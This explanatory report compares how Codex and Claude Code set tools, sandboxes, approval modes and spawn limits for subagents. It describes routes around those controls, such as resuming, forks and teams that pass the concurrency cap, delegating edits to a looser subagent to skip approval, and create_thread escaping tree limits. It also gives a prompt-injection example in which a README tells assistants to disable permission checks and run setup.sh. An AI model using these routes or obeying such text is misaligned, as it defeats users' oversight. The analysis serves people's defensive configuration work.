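# Permissions of root agents and subagents in AI coding assistants: who may create threads, send messages and give approval

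## Root agents, subagents and the layers of permission

An AI coding assistant is a program that lets a language model read and edit a software project's files and run commands. In two such assistants, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, the agent that deals with the user can start other agents, give each a piece of the work and collect the results. The agent at the top of the session is the root agent, which some documentation calls the main agent, the orchestrator or the lead. An agent started by another agent is a subagent, also called a worker or a child.

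When a session has several agents, it is unclear how far the user's permission extends. Someone who lets Codex edit a repository has not clearly agreed that four subagents may edit it too, or that one of them may start a fifth. The program around the models has to settle this, using tool lists, rules, questions to the user and limits that the operating system enforces.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. A second program, the harness, reads that text and acts on it by changing files and running commands. Chen (2026), in *Unlocking the Codex harness*, uses "harness" for the agent loop and logic beneath every version of Codex, from the command-line tool to the web app.

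In the Codex agent loop, as Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), the harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, the user's request and a list of tool definitions, each with a name, a description and parameters. The list includes a tool that runs shell commands, one that updates a plan, a web search, and any tools the user has added through MCP servers. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for plugging outside tools into an assistant. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a tool call, a structured request to run, for example, `ls` and report the output. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of calls, until the model returns a message and control passes back to the user. Codex calls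 the whole process, from the user's request to that message, a turn, and the stored conversation that contains the turns a thread.

The harness controls what the model can do, because a tool call has no effect until the harness executes it. The harness can also refuse the call, ask a person to approve it, or run the command in a sandbox. A refusal is returned to the model as text, like any other tool output, and the loop continues.

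### Why one agent starts others

Each new turn carries the history of the earlier ones, and the model's context window limits how many tokens (units of text) it can process in one call. A test run that prints thousands of lines uses up that space. OpenAI's *Subagents* (June 2026) warns that even with a large window, a session can become less reliable as less relevant detail accumulates and buries the useful information. A subagent does such work in its own context and returns a summary. Several subagents can also work at once, which suits reading, testing and triage. OpenAI advises more care when agents edit code in parallel, because their changes can conflict. Each subagent also uses tokens of its own.

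Specialised roles affect permissions most directly, because delegation can reduce authority as well as multiply it. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation of November 2026 lists enforcing constraints by limiting tools as one purpose of subagents. Claude Code's built-in Explore agent, for instance, searches a codebase without the Write and Edit tools.

In Codex, a subagent is a thread that, unlike a function call, persists after returning its result. InfoQ (2026) describes the Codex thread as a durable container that can be created, resumed, forked and archived. *Codex Source Dive (III)*, an outside author's reading of the source code, gives an example in which a root agent moves a checkout service to a new billing library. The root agent starts a subagent under the task name `schema_audit`, and Codex gives it the address `/root/schema_audit`. The subagent compares the old interface with the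 new one and reports, then remains available with its history. The root agent can ask it for clarification, wake it for a second task or interrupt it. Codex can also restore it after a restart because it stores the link between parent and child.

Claude Code comes close to this. It keeps a subagent's transcript for 30 days by default, and sending a message to a finished subagent resumes it with the tools it had before. The built-in Explore and Plan agents are exceptions because they run once and return no ID that the root agent could use to resume them.

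A permission system has more to do when threads persist. It only has to check a function when someone calls it, but a thread with an address can receive new work an hour later, perhaps from an agent that did not create it. A permission decision that made sense for the original task may not suit the new one.

### Work tools and control tools

An agent's tools fall into two groups. Work tools act on the task by reading files, editing them or running tests. Control tools act on agents or the session by starting an agent, sending it a message, interrupting it or listing the others.

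OpenAI's Responses API, which developers use to call its models from their own programs, handles control actions separately from the functions developers define. The November 2026 documentation of its multi-agent beta lists six control actions: `spawn_agent`, `send_message`, `followup_task`, `wait_agent`, `interrupt_agent` and `list_agents`. OpenAI's servers run these. Functions that a developer defines, such as one that looks up a record, go to the developer's application, which runs them and returns the output. A developer can therefore refuse a file edit in the application's own code, but a request to start an agent is never sent to that code for execution. The Agents API, a separate OpenAI service that runs whole agent sessions, follows the same pattern. OpenAI wrote in October 2026 that the harness supplies that service's control tools and the developer does not declare them.

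A system can implement the tools for coordinating agents separately from its other tools without giving them separate permissions. In the Responses API, every agent in the tree has access to the same tools. Claude Code lists `Agent` and `SendMessage` alongside `Read` and `Bash`, but withholds some session-level controls from ordinary subagents, including the tool that ends the main conversation.

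The two kinds of tool do different kinds of damage. A reviewer can find a bad edit in the repository. A control tool lets an agent get work done through another agent, which may have tools the first one lacks.

An agent can also use its work tools to change controls indirectly. Claude Code stores custom subagent definitions as files, detects changes within seconds and uses the new version at the next delegation. An agent with permission to edit those files can therefore change what a later subagent may do. Codex also keeps project-level agent definitions in the `.codex` folder, but its default sandbox makes that folder read-only if it exists.

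### One command through four layers

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (May 2026) describes two layers of control in Codex. The sandbox mode sets what a command can technically do, and the approval policy sets when Codex must ask before acting. A finer division into four layers also covers Claude Code: the tools the harness shows to an agent, the calls the permission rules allow, the calls that need approval, and the actions the sandbox prevents.

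Suppose a subagent called `test_worker` has to add a test for refunds and requests the shell command `cp tests/template.py tests/test_refund.py`, which copies a template into a new file.

If the tool list for `test_worker` doesn't include a shell, the model can't call one. In Claude Code, a subagent's definition can include an allowlist, `tools`, and a denylist, `disallowedTools`. Both apply to whole tools, so a denylist entry for a single kind of command, such as `Bash(git push *)`, removes the entire Bash tool from the subagent.

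That makes the tool list a coarse control, especially for the shell. A subagent without the Edit and Write tools may still be able to write files through Bash, by using `cp` or redirecting a command's output to a file. Anthropic states that its example subagent, which has Read, Grep, Glob and Bash, cannot edit or write files, but this is true only of the Edit and Write tools. Whether `test_worker` can create its test with Bash alone therefore depends on the remaining layers.

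Permission rules apply to the content of a call. A deny rule for `Bash(cp *)` in Claude Code's settings would block `cp` commands for the root agent and its subagents but leave the rest of the shell usable. To restrict only one subagent, the user can attach a hook, a script that Claude Code runs before each tool call. Anthropic's example hook allows read-only database queries and blocks those that write. When it blocks a query, the subagent receives a message with the reason.

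Rules of this sort depend on the text of a command, which may not show what the command will do. When a subagent works in its own isolated copy of a repository, Claude Code rejects a shell command outright if it cannot verify from the text that any Git operation will stay inside that copy. This can happen, for example, when the command's name isn't known until run time.

Whether Codex asks for approval depends on the settings and on where the new file goes. For a version-controlled folder, Codex recommends a preset that lets the copy run without asking, because `tests/` is inside the workspace. If the file were going outside the workspace, Codex would ask first. Under the stricter `untrusted` policy, it would ask before making the copy, as it does for any command that can change state. OpenAI's *Subagents* (the configuration guide, which has the same title as the concepts page) adds that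 the request appears with the label of the thread it came from, so the user can open that thread before answering. If nobody can answer during a run, the action fails and the parent workflow receives the error.

Codex uses operating system features to enforce the sandbox while the command runs: Seatbelt on macOS, and `bwrap` and `seccomp` on Linux. A read-only sandbox blocks the write to `tests/test_refund.py` whether the command uses `cp` or a Python script. The default sandbox allows this write but blocks others, such as writes to the `.git` folder, even though that folder is inside the workspace.

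An approval can let a command run outside the sandbox, and many approval requests are for that purpose. Bolin notes that the sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, while tools from MCP servers must enforce their own limits. If `test_worker` created the same file through an MCP server, Codex's sandbox would not apply.

Unlike these layers, text in the prompt doesn't block any action. Codex describes the sandbox to the model in the prompt, which may only prevent some futile calls. OpenAI's sample agent `pr_explorer` has a read-only sandbox, while its `browser_debugger` agent is instructed not to edit application code but has a sandbox that lets it write anywhere in the workspace outside the protected folders. If the model disregards the instruction, the recommended approval settings will let the edit through.

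### Least privilege, the confused deputy and prompt injection

Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its task needs. A subagent that reviews a pull request needs to read the code and report on it, but not change it. OpenAI's sample `reviewer` runs in a read-only sandbox, and the company's guide recommends giving each custom agent "a tool surface that matches that job". Least privilege limits the harm from mistakes as well as attacks, since a reviewer that misreads its task still cannot overwrite anything through the shell.

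A confused deputy is a component that a less privileged caller leads into using its authority on the caller's behalf. Suppose a subagent has no shell, but its root agent may run `git push`. The subagent reports that the tests pass, the user has approved the release and the branch is ready to push, so the root agent pushes it. No permission check fails, because the harness checks the root agent's call against the root agent's permissions, which allow a push. The problem is that the claim of approval came from an agent with no power to give it. Claude Code puts a header on each subagent's report stating that any instructions or claims of approval in it are the subagent's words and carry no authority from the user. The header helps only if the model follows it, but a permission rule requiring the user's approval for every push would apply even if the model ignored the header.

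A subagent's report can also pass on a hostile instruction through prompt injection, in which a model mistakes text in a file, web page or message for an instruction from someone entitled to give one. For example, a subagent might read an outside library's README file and find a line telling AI assistants to switch off permission checks and run `setup.sh`. If the subagent has no shell, it can't run the script, but it can repeat the line in its report. The root agent may well have a shell and could then run the script itself.

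For this reason, Claude Code scans each final report. It adds a warning line above any report that mentions certain permission settings, and it alters text that imitates its own system messages so that the text reads as ordinary text. The scan does not determine whether the content is malicious, and Anthropic says it is no substitute for restricting what a subagent can reach. OpenAI reduces exposure earlier by having Codex search a cached index of the web by default instead of fetching live pages, but it still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

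### What a harness has to decide for each agent

A harness has four questions to answer for every agent in a session, and the products answer them differently.

A subagent in the Responses API can create its own subagents, with no fixed limit on depth, while in June 2026 Codex by default let only the root agent create them. A Codex subagent inherits the session's sandbox policy unless its own definition changes it, and a Claude Code subagent can have its own tool list. In the Responses API, an agent can message an idle agent with `send_message`, which leaves it idle, or with `followup_task`, which starts it. In Claude Code, only the permission system or the user's own messages can grant approval. Codex sends approval requests to the user by default, but the user can have it route eligible requests to a reviewer agent, which decides in the user's place.

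## Who may create agent threads, how deep and how many

An agent starts a subagent by calling a tool, `spawn_agent` in Codex and `Agent` in Claude Code. If the harness doesn't give an agent this tool, the agent has to do the work itself. Otherwise, the harness checks each call against any limits on the depth of the agent tree and the number of agents working at once. Default depth limits range from one layer of subagents to no fixed limit, and the default number of subagents allowed at once ranges from 3 to 20. None of these defaults stops a session from creating hundreds of subagents one after another.

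### A spawn in Codex, step by step

Suppose a root agent has started a subagent, `/root/reviewer`, to review a pull request, and the user has raised the depth limit so that the reviewer can start its own subagent. To have another agent run the tests, the reviewer calls `spawn_agent` with a task name, `tester`, and a message that describes the work. *Codex CLI Multi-Agent Orchestration v2* (Vaughan, 2026) lists these as the only required arguments.

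Optional arguments select a role, a model and a level of reasoning effort. Another, `fork_turns`, sets how much of the parent's conversation the child starts with. According to *Codex Source Dive (III)*, the reviewer can pass on nothing, the last few turns or the full history. If it passes on nothing, the tester has only the message to work from, so the message must include details such as the branch and the test command. The full history includes pages of review notes the tester doesn't need.

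Codex then copies the parent's working directory, sandbox and approval policy to the child, applies any settings changes that the role or model arguments require, and records the child's parent, depth, path and role.

`AgentRegistry` counts the agents in the session's tree. The registry reserves a slot for the tester before Codex admits it, and the call fails if no slot is left. The whole tree shares one registry, so the reviewer's children and the root agent's other children count toward the same limit. OpenAI's commit *feat: cap number of agents* includes a test that a dropped reservation releases its slot, so a spawn that fails halfway doesn't reduce capacity for the rest of the session.

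Once a slot is reserved, Codex creates the thread and registers it as `/root/reviewer/tester`, the parent's path followed by the task name. The registry entry also contains an ID, a nickname, the role and the latest task. Every path begins at `/root`, and Codex rejects reserved names and ambiguous fragments.

Codex then stores the link between parent and child and sends the tester its first message. The reviewer's call returns the new path, and the reviewer can keep reviewing while the tester works.

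OpenAI's commits confirm the capacity and depth checks, while the order of the other steps comes from the *Source Dive*'s reading of the code. The root session has depth 0, and its children have depth 1. Codex originally compared the depth with a hard-coded limit. The commit *Add configurable agent spawn depth (#12251)* made the limit configurable, with a default of 1, and turned off the collaboration tools in children that reach it. With default settings, the reviewer in this example would therefore have no `spawn_agent` tool.

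### Permission to spawn and the decision to spawn

The harness determines whether an agent may start a subagent, but someone also has to decide that one is needed. OpenAI changed who decides this in Codex during 2026. According to OpenAI's April documentation, multi-agent work was an experimental feature that users had to switch on, and Codex could then decide when to start an agent. By June the feature was on by default, but Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked.

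In the Responses API, developers can ask for the same restraint by adding an instruction to the prompt, though this doesn't remove `spawn_agent` from the model's tools. One of OpenAI's sample instructions tells the model not to start subagents without an explicit request, and another encourages it to delegate whenever parallel work would help.

A setting in the harness would be a firmer limit. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a `delegation` setting in Codex that controls whether subagents can start at all in a thread or a single turn. OpenAI's list of agent settings from the same month doesn't include it, so users should confirm that their version accepts the setting before relying on it.

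In Claude Code, the model decides when to delegate by comparing the task with each subagent's description. A user can guarantee that a particular subagent runs by typing its name after an `@` sign. A user can also prevent a subagent from delegating by leaving `Agent` out of its tool list, or block a particular type of subagent with a deny rule in the settings.

If a user runs a whole Claude Code session under an agent definition, the entry `Agent(worker, researcher)` in that definition lets the agent start only those two types. In a subagent's definition, according to Anthropic, Claude Code ignores the list in brackets, so the subagent can start other types too, as long as it has not reached the depth limit. A user who copies the entry from a session's definition into a subagent's may therefore grant more permission than they intended.

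### The limits compared

| Product and date of documentation | Layers of subagents | Number at the same time | Total in a session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, June 2026 | 1 by default | 6 open threads by default | No limit listed |
| Responses API multi-agent beta, November 2026 | No fixed limit | 3 active subagents by default | No fixed limit |
| Claude Code subagents, November 2026 | 3 by default | 20 running subagents by default | No limit |
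| Claude Code agent teams, October 2026 | Teammates cannot create teammates | No hard limit on teammates | No hard limit on teammates |

The numbers in the third column count different things. OpenAI's API counts active turns by subagents anywhere in the tree and excludes the root agent. Claude Code counts running subagents. Codex counts open threads, and a thread stays open after its task ends, so a finished subagent may still count toward the limit until Codex closes its thread.

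That could explain a problem a Codex user described in the forum post *Sub Agent Limit Bug*. The user could normally start six subagents but began getting the error "agent thread limit reached" after starting two. The session was about 30 hours old and had about 1,400 turns. Waiting 12 hours didn't help, but restarting the editor and opening a new session brought the limit back to six. Four threads accidentally left open would produce these symptoms, although nobody in the discussion confirmed this cause.

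The Codex figures may also be out of date. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* for June 2026 gives the same defaults of six threads and one layer, but lists them beside an older set of control tools, including `send_input` and `close_agent`. Codex has since added MultiAgent V2, a second version of its multi-agent system with the tools `send_message` and `followup_task`. According to an automated review of a May 2026 pull request by aibrahim-oai (2026), in *[codex] Add model multi-agent system overlay*, V2 takes its limit from a different setting, `max_concurrent_threads_per_session`, and rejects `agents.max_threads`.

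By July, a user was describing everyday use of V2 in the forum post *Codex cli can no longer spawn subagents with specific models or reasoning*. The pull request also belongs to a series that pins the multi-agent version separately for each thread, so two threads in one installation could have different rules. For a Codex session in late 2026, the June defaults are at best a starting point, and the thread's multi-agent version determines which setting applies.

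### How Claude Code came to allow nesting

Until June 2026, only the root agent in Claude Code could start subagents. A guide by Kno2gether, an AI tutorial website, dates the change to version 2.1.172, which Anthropic released on 9 June. In that version, subagents could start their own subagents by default, up to a maximum of five layers that users couldn't change. Anthropic's documentation still stated at the time that subagents could not start others. A user who had read it and gave a subagent the full set of tools would have had no reason to expect that subagent to delegate.

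By November the default was three layers, and users could change it with the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_MAX_SUBAGENT_SPAWN_DEPTH`. A value of 1 turns nesting off and restores the old arrangement. Users could also now limit the number of running subagents, a control Kno2gether had listed as unavailable, with `CLAUDE_CODE_MAX_CONCURRENT_SUBAGENTS`, which requires version 2.1.217 or later.

Nesting is useful when a delegated task divides into parts. Anthropic's example is a reviewer that starts a verifier for each problem it finds. The verifiers report to the reviewer, which sends one summary to the root agent. If only the root agent could start subagents, it would have to receive the reviewer's findings, start the verifiers and read every report.

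When a subagent reaches the depth limit, Claude Code removes the `Agent` tool from its list, so the subagent does all its work itself. A fork keeps the tool in its list, but calling it at the depth limit returns an error. Claude Code leaves the tool there because a fork starts with a copy of its parent's conversation and identical tool definitions, so its first request can reuse text the service has already processed and costs less. A fork can't start another fork at any depth.

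### Ways past the concurrency limit

When 20 subagents are running in a Claude Code session, a call to start another fails with an error message that includes an instruction not to retry. Calls succeed again once the number drops below 20. The check applies only to new subagents that the model starts with the `Agent` tool, so the number can still rise in several other ways.

A resumed subagent counts towards the limit, but Claude Code doesn't check the limit before resuming it. If 20 subagents are running and the root agent resumes five that had finished, 25 will be running, and six must finish before the root agent can start a new one. A subagent with the `SendMessage` tool can also resume others, so taking `Agent` away from a subagent stops it from creating agents but may not stop it from resuming finished ones.

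A user can start a fork with the `/subtask` command even when all the slots are full, and Claude Code doesn't enforce the limit in sessions with its `ultracode` option active. The limit of 20 therefore applies only to new delegation by the model. It can't serve as a strict ceiling on the number of agents running on a computer, which someone might need if, for instance, each agent runs a test suite that uses a lot of memory.

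The limit also does not apply to agent teams. A team has a lead, the user's main session, and teammates, which are separate Claude Code sessions that can message one another directly. The feature is experimental and off by default. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* recommends three to five teammates for most work but sets no hard maximum.

Only the lead can create teammates and manage the team, and it remains the lead for the whole session. A teammate can't start its own team, but it can start ordinary subagents. These must run in the foreground if the teammate runs inside the lead's terminal.

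Enabling teams also changes the `Agent` tool: in an interactive session, any subagent that the root agent names starts as a teammate, unless it is a fork or the call asks for an isolated copy of the repository. Claude sometimes names subagents on its own initiative so that it can message them later, and Claude Code doesn't ask the user to confirm the launch. Claude can therefore create a teammate even if the user never asked for a team, and unlike an ordinary subagent, that teammate doesn't count towards the limit of 20.

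### How large a tree can grow

A deeper tree can have many more subagents, because each agent in one layer can start several in the next. If every agent starts *b* subagents and the tree has *d* layers of subagents, the total is *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ. With four subagents per agent and the three layers that Claude Code allows by default, there are 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 subagents.

| Subagents started by each agent | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 5 layers |
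|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 62 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 84 | 1,364 |
| 6 | 6 | 42 | 258 | 9,330 |

The five-layer column matches Claude Code's limit in June. Few tasks would fill such a tree, since most subagents have no reason to delegate. But an instruction such as "split the work among several agents", harmless when given to a root agent, can produce hundreds of subagents if every agent receives and follows it. OpenAI warns Codex users of this when they raise the depth limit, and recommends keeping the default of 1 unless they specifically need agents that delegate further.

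A tree of 84 agents can't all run at once under a limit of 20. How many can run depends on whether a subagent that is waiting for its own children still counts toward the limit. In Claude Code, a subagent that has started others waits by default for their reports before it finishes, but Anthropic's documentation doesn't specify whether it counts as running while it waits.

If a waiting subagent counts, the 4 subagents in the top layer and the 16 below them fill all 20 slots, and none of the 64 in the bottom layer can start. The 16 would receive errors and, since the error includes an instruction not to retry, would probably do the work themselves. The session could finish with 20 subagents instead of 84. If a waiting subagent doesn't count, the top layer's four slots become free, and more open as the subagents in the middle layer start their children and wait for them. Up to 20 of the 64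 could then run at the same time.

When a user runs Claude Code non-interactively with fork mode off, nested subagents start in the background and their parent doesn't wait for them. If the parent finishes first, it gives up its slot, and any child still running reports to the main conversation.

There is stronger evidence in OpenAI's API documentation. The API's limit applies to active turns, and an agent calls `wait_agent` in the middle of a turn. According to a comment in OpenAI's sample code, an agent that waits for another can prevent the whole response from ending, which suggests that its turn stays active while it waits. If so, the default limit of three can also restrict depth, even though the API sets no depth limit. If the root agent starts a planner, the planner starts a coder, the coder starts a tester, and each waits for the next, the three subagents fill all the slots and the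 tester cannot start a fourth. A deeper tree is possible if the parents end their turns instead of waiting.

### Total number and cost

A depth limit restricts which agents may delegate, and a concurrency limit restricts how many agents run at once. A session can stay within both limits and still create any number of agents. For example, a Claude Code root agent can start 20 subagents and collect their results, and if it does this five times, it creates 100 subagents in a single layer without an error.

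Codex has an experimental tool, `spawn_agents_on_csv`, that reads a table and starts one subagent for each row, for example to review every component in a large application. With 200 rows and six subagents running at a time, Codex would work through the table in 34 rounds. Each subagent has a default time limit of 30 minutes, so the job would take 17 hours if all of them used it in full. The concurrency limit protects the user's computer and makes the job take longer, but it hardly changes the bill.

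To limit cost, a harness has to count what its agents consume. Claude Code's `maxTurns` setting ends a subagent's run after a fixed number of turns and marks its output as partial. The limit applies to each subagent separately, and the root agent can resume a stopped subagent to continue the work. A limit on the whole tree of agents would be more useful for controlling cost. Vaughan describes one for Codex, `rollout_token_budget`, which caps the total tokens that a thread and its subagents use. In his example, a session in which Codex may delegate freely has up to six threads and a budget of 50,000 tokens, or about 8,300 per thread if divided equally among six. When the budget runs out, the parent agent has to write its answer from whatever work is complete.

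OpenAI's June list of agent settings includes neither this budget nor the `delegation` setting that Vaughan describes alongside it. If the budget works as he describes, it is the only one of these controls that directly limits what a session can spend. The other two would also matter less for cost, since a deep or wide tree would exhaust the budget sooner instead of increasing the total spent.

### New top-level threads

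An agent that calls `spawn_agent` adds a child to its own tree. The Codex desktop app has also provided tools that act on top-level threads, which are the separate tasks a user sees in the app. Each of these threads has its own root agent. `create_thread` starts a new task, and `send_message_to_thread` sends a message to an existing one. Other tools, such as `list_threads` and `read_thread`, only retrieve information.

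The difference matters because Codex applies its limits to each tree separately. According to the *Source Dive*, the component that enforces them belongs to one root agent and its descendants. A new top-level thread would presumably start at depth 0 with a full set of slots. An agent whose tree had reached its limit of six threads could then get six more by creating a task, and a subagent that couldn't delegate because it was at the depth limit could create a root agent that could. The two trees would also have no recorded link, so archiving the original session would leave the new one in place. The *Source Dive* doesn't discuss `create_thread`, and these consequences follow only if Codex treats a thread that an agent creates like one that a user opens.

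Codex's tools for creating and messaging threads have not been reliably available. In *Inter-task tools lacks codex_app MCP replacement*, a 2026 forum post, a user reported that `create_thread` still appeared in the tool list but failed when called. The error message pointed to an MCP server named `codex_app`, which had no working replacement. `send_message_to_thread` and `handoff_thread` were missing, though some tools for listing and reading threads remained. The user's tasks often ran in remote containers, and someone replied that Codex appeared to have started filtering the tools out of remote tasks without an announcement.

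Even if that explanation is right, it concerns where a task runs and doesn't settle whether a subagent in a local task receives `create_thread` along with its root agent. Anyone relying on the depth limit to ensure that only the root agent can delegate would have to check which tools subagents actually receive, and remove `create_thread` if it is among them.

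## What tools and permissions a new subagent receives

A harness can set a new subagent's permissions in three ways. It can copy the parent's permissions, copy them and remove some, or use the permissions in the subagent's own definition, which may allow things the parent can't do.

When a subagent is created, OpenAI's Responses API copies the parent's tools and permissions, Claude Code mostly narrows them, and OpenCode, an open-source coding assistant, replaces them. Codex copies the parent's sandbox and lets a role change it, but some of the parent's settings then override the role. A product can also treat tools and approval settings differently. Claude Code, for instance, narrows a subagent's tools but can let it edit files without asking, even when its parent has to ask.

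### One tool list for every agent

In a Responses API request, the developer specifies one list of tools and one model, and every agent in the tree uses both. In the sample output that OpenAI published in November 2026, the call that starts a subagent has only three arguments: a task name, the amount of conversation to copy and a message. None of them selects a role or removes a tool. OpenAI also tells each agent that all agents have the same tools, using a prompt instruction that developers can't edit or delete.

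A developer who wants a subagent to have fewer tools has to enforce the restriction in the application. Each function call arrives with the path of the agent that made it, such as `/root/reviewer`, so the application could refuse to run `delete_record` for any agent except `/root`. The function would still appear in the subagent's tool list, so the subagent might try to call it.

Setting different rules for different subagents is harder because the parent agent chooses each task name. If the application lets `/root/deployer` release software, the root agent can give any subagent that permission by giving it that name. The application also can't check tools that OpenAI runs on its own servers, such as web search.

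### How Claude Code narrows a tool list

Claude Code starts with the tools available in the main conversation, both its built-in tools and those from MCP servers. According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, it then removes tools in this order:

1. A filter removes a short list of tools reserved for the main conversation, such as `AskUserQuestion`, which puts a question to the user.
2. If the subagent runs in the background, another filter removes all built-in tools except those on a fixed list. It leaves MCP tools alone.
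3. Claude Code removes every tool that the subagent's definition lists under `disallowedTools`.
4. If the definition has a `tools` field, Claude Code removes every tool that the field doesn't list.

These steps are set operations. Let *P* be the main conversation's tools, *F* the tools that the first filter removes, *B* the tools that may run in the background, *D* the denylist and *T* the allowlist. The subagent receives:

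- in the foreground: ((*P* − *F*) − *D*) ∩ *T*
- in the background: (((*P* − *F*) ∩ *B*) − *D*) ∩ *T*

The last operation applies only if there is a `tools` field. Each step only removes tools, so their order doesn't affect the result. A tool on both the allowlist and the denylist is always removed, and adding `AskUserQuestion` to the allowlist doesn't restore it.

Suppose a user defines a subagent that checks whether a release is ready:

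```
---
name: release-checker
description: Checks whether a release is ready
tools: Read, Grep, Bash, Edit, AskUserQuestion, ListAgents, mcp__tracker__*
disallowedTools: Edit, mcp__tracker__close_issue
---
```

The main conversation has ten tools: `Read`, `Grep`, `Bash`, `Edit`, `Write`, `Agent`, `AskUserQuestion`, `ListAgents`, and two from an issue tracker's MCP server, `read_issue` and `close_issue`. The subagent has not reached the depth limit, so the first filter keeps `Agent`.

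| Step | In the foreground | In the background |
|---|---|---|
| First filter | Removes `AskUserQuestion` | Removes `AskUserQuestion` |
| Background filter | Does not apply | Removes `ListAgents` |
| `disallowedTools` | Removes Edit and `close_issue` | Removes Edit and `close_issue` |
| `tools` | Removes Write and `Agent` | Removes Write and `Agent` |
| Final list | Read, Grep, Bash, `ListAgents`, `read_issue` | Read, Grep, Bash, `read_issue` |

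A spelling mistake can leave a subagent with too few tools or too many. A misspelled tool name in `tools` matches nothing, so the subagent gets one tool fewer. If no entry matches, Claude Code usually refuses to start the subagent. Claude Code ignores field names it doesn't recognise and reports no error in the session. If the user writes `disallowed_tools` instead of `disallowedTools`, the whole denylist has no effect, and a subagent that relies on it alone keeps every tool the user meant to remove. Since version 2.1.296, the debug log has named unrecognised fields, but only users who run Claude Code with `--debug` will see it. An allowlist of the needed tools is therefore safer than a denylist, although Claude Code would also ignore a misspelled `tools` field.

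### Foreground, background and forks

The release checker has `ListAgents` in the foreground but not in the background, although its definition is the same. Claude Code starts subagents in the background by default and doesn't report the missing tool unless the subagent would have no tools left. A subagent that a user has tested in the foreground may therefore be unable to do the same work in the background.

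In non-interactive sessions, the model can choose whether to wait for a subagent. If it waits, the subagent runs in the foreground and can receive more tools than it would in the background. Resuming a subagent doesn't change its tools, so one that started in the foreground keeps the larger set when it resumes in the background.

So the background filter is a poor way to enforce a restriction. A more reliable way to keep `ListAgents` from the release checker is to put it in `disallowedTools`, which works in both places.

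A fork skips both filters and keeps its parent's exact tool list, so in the example a fork of the main conversation has all ten tools. Claude Code therefore uses the copy rule for forks and the narrowing rule for other subagents.

Claude can start a fork on its own when fork mode is on, which has been the default since version 2.1.302. If a user defines a reviewer subagent with three tools and asks for a review, Claude might instead give the work to a fork that can edit every file. The user can prevent this by calling the reviewer with an `@` sign or by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_FORK_SUBAGENT` to 0 to turn fork mode off.

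### How a child can gain tools

Claude Code's four steps only remove tools, but other fields in a subagent's definition can add them. The `memory` field gives a subagent a folder for notes that it keeps between conversations, and Claude Code automatically enables Read, Write and Edit so that the subagent can manage those notes. If the user gives a reviewer only Read, Grep and Glob and later adds `memory: project`, the reviewer can also write and edit. Anthropic's documentation doesn't mention a rule confining these tools to the memory folder.

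The `mcpServers` field can connect a subagent to a server that the main conversation doesn't use. Anthropic recommends this to keep the server's tool descriptions from taking up space in the main conversation. For example, a `database-reader` subagent could have a database connection that the root agent lacks. The root agent could still get data from the database by asking the subagent for it.

Agent files often come with a repository, so Claude Code restricts what they can connect to. Since version 2.1.238, it has loaded servers defined in a project's agent file only after the user trusts the folder the file came from. It ignores `mcpServers`, `hooks` and `permissionMode` in subagents that come with a plugin.

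### Permission modes in Claude Code

A subagent's tool list determines which tools it can call, and its permission mode determines which calls run without the user's approval. The default mode asks for approval before file edits and many shell commands. The `acceptEdits` mode allows file edits without asking, and `bypassPermissions` skips nearly all approval requests. In `auto` mode, a classifier judges the calls. The `plan` mode is for exploring and planning before any changes, and `dontAsk` refuses calls that would otherwise require asking the user.

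A subagent's definition can set a mode, but the main conversation's mode determines whether Claude Code uses it.

| Mode of the main conversation | Mode of the subagent |
|---|---|
| `bypassPermissions`, `acceptEdits` or `auto` | The main conversation's mode, whatever the definition sets |
| `plan` | `plan`, whatever the definition sets; a definition with `dontAsk` also turns requests into refusals |
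| Default or `dontAsk` | The mode in the definition, unless it is `bypassPermissions`, or `auto` when that isn't available |

In the first row, the session's permissive mode overrides the subagent's stricter one. If a user defines a `researcher` subagent with `permissionMode: plan` and no tool list, then switches the session to `acceptEdits` for another task, the researcher also runs in `acceptEdits` and can edit files without asking. To block the Edit tool in every mode, the user has to give the subagent a tool list that leaves out Edit.

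The last row allows the reverse, a subagent with looser permissions than the root agent. In a session in default mode, the root agent has to ask before editing a file, but a subagent whose definition sets `acceptEdits` doesn't. The root agent can therefore get a file edited without asking the user by giving the edit to that subagent. In version 2.1.267, Anthropic closed the largest gap of this kind by preventing subagents from running in `bypassPermissions` unless the main conversation does.

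### Sandbox and approval settings in Codex

Codex first copies the parent's sandbox and approval policy to a new subagent. A custom agent's file can then change them, for example with `sandbox_mode = "read-only"`, and any optional setting the file omits is inherited from the parent session. Finally, according to OpenAI's June 2026 documentation, Codex reapplies the choices the user made while the session was running, even if they conflict with the file. A guide to Codex SDK, a third-party library, describes the same order.

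Whether a subagent keeps the permissions set in its own file depends on how its parent session got its permissions. For example, a `reviewer` whose file makes it read-only stays read-only if the parent session's write access to the workspace comes from the session's configuration file and the user hasn't changed that access during the session. If the user has given the session full access with the `/permissions` command, the reviewer gets full access too. The same happens if the user started Codex with `--yolo`, which turns off both the sandbox and approval requests.

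This order also protects users who tighten permissions. If a user switches a session to read-only, Codex starts a `worker` as read-only even if its file allows writing. OpenAI's rule gives priority to the user's most recent decision, which may be the right choice when that decision conflicts with an old file. But a user who loosens the sandbox for one command by the root agent may not expect the change to apply to a reviewer that starts an hour later.

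In *Codex cli can no longer spawn subagents with specific models or reasoning*, a user shared a summary, written by Codex, of how a set of plugins handles subagent permissions. The plugins start reviewers only from a read-only parent, and test runners from a parent that can write to the workspace. They also check each child's actual role and permissions before accepting its result. Codex concludes in the summary that an agent's file can't safely restrict a child of a more powerful parent. According to OpenAI's documentation, however, the file's restriction holds unless the user makes a conflicting choice during the session. Whoever writes the file can't know what its users will choose, so checking each child's permissions is a sensible precaution.

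### The hidden role field in Codex

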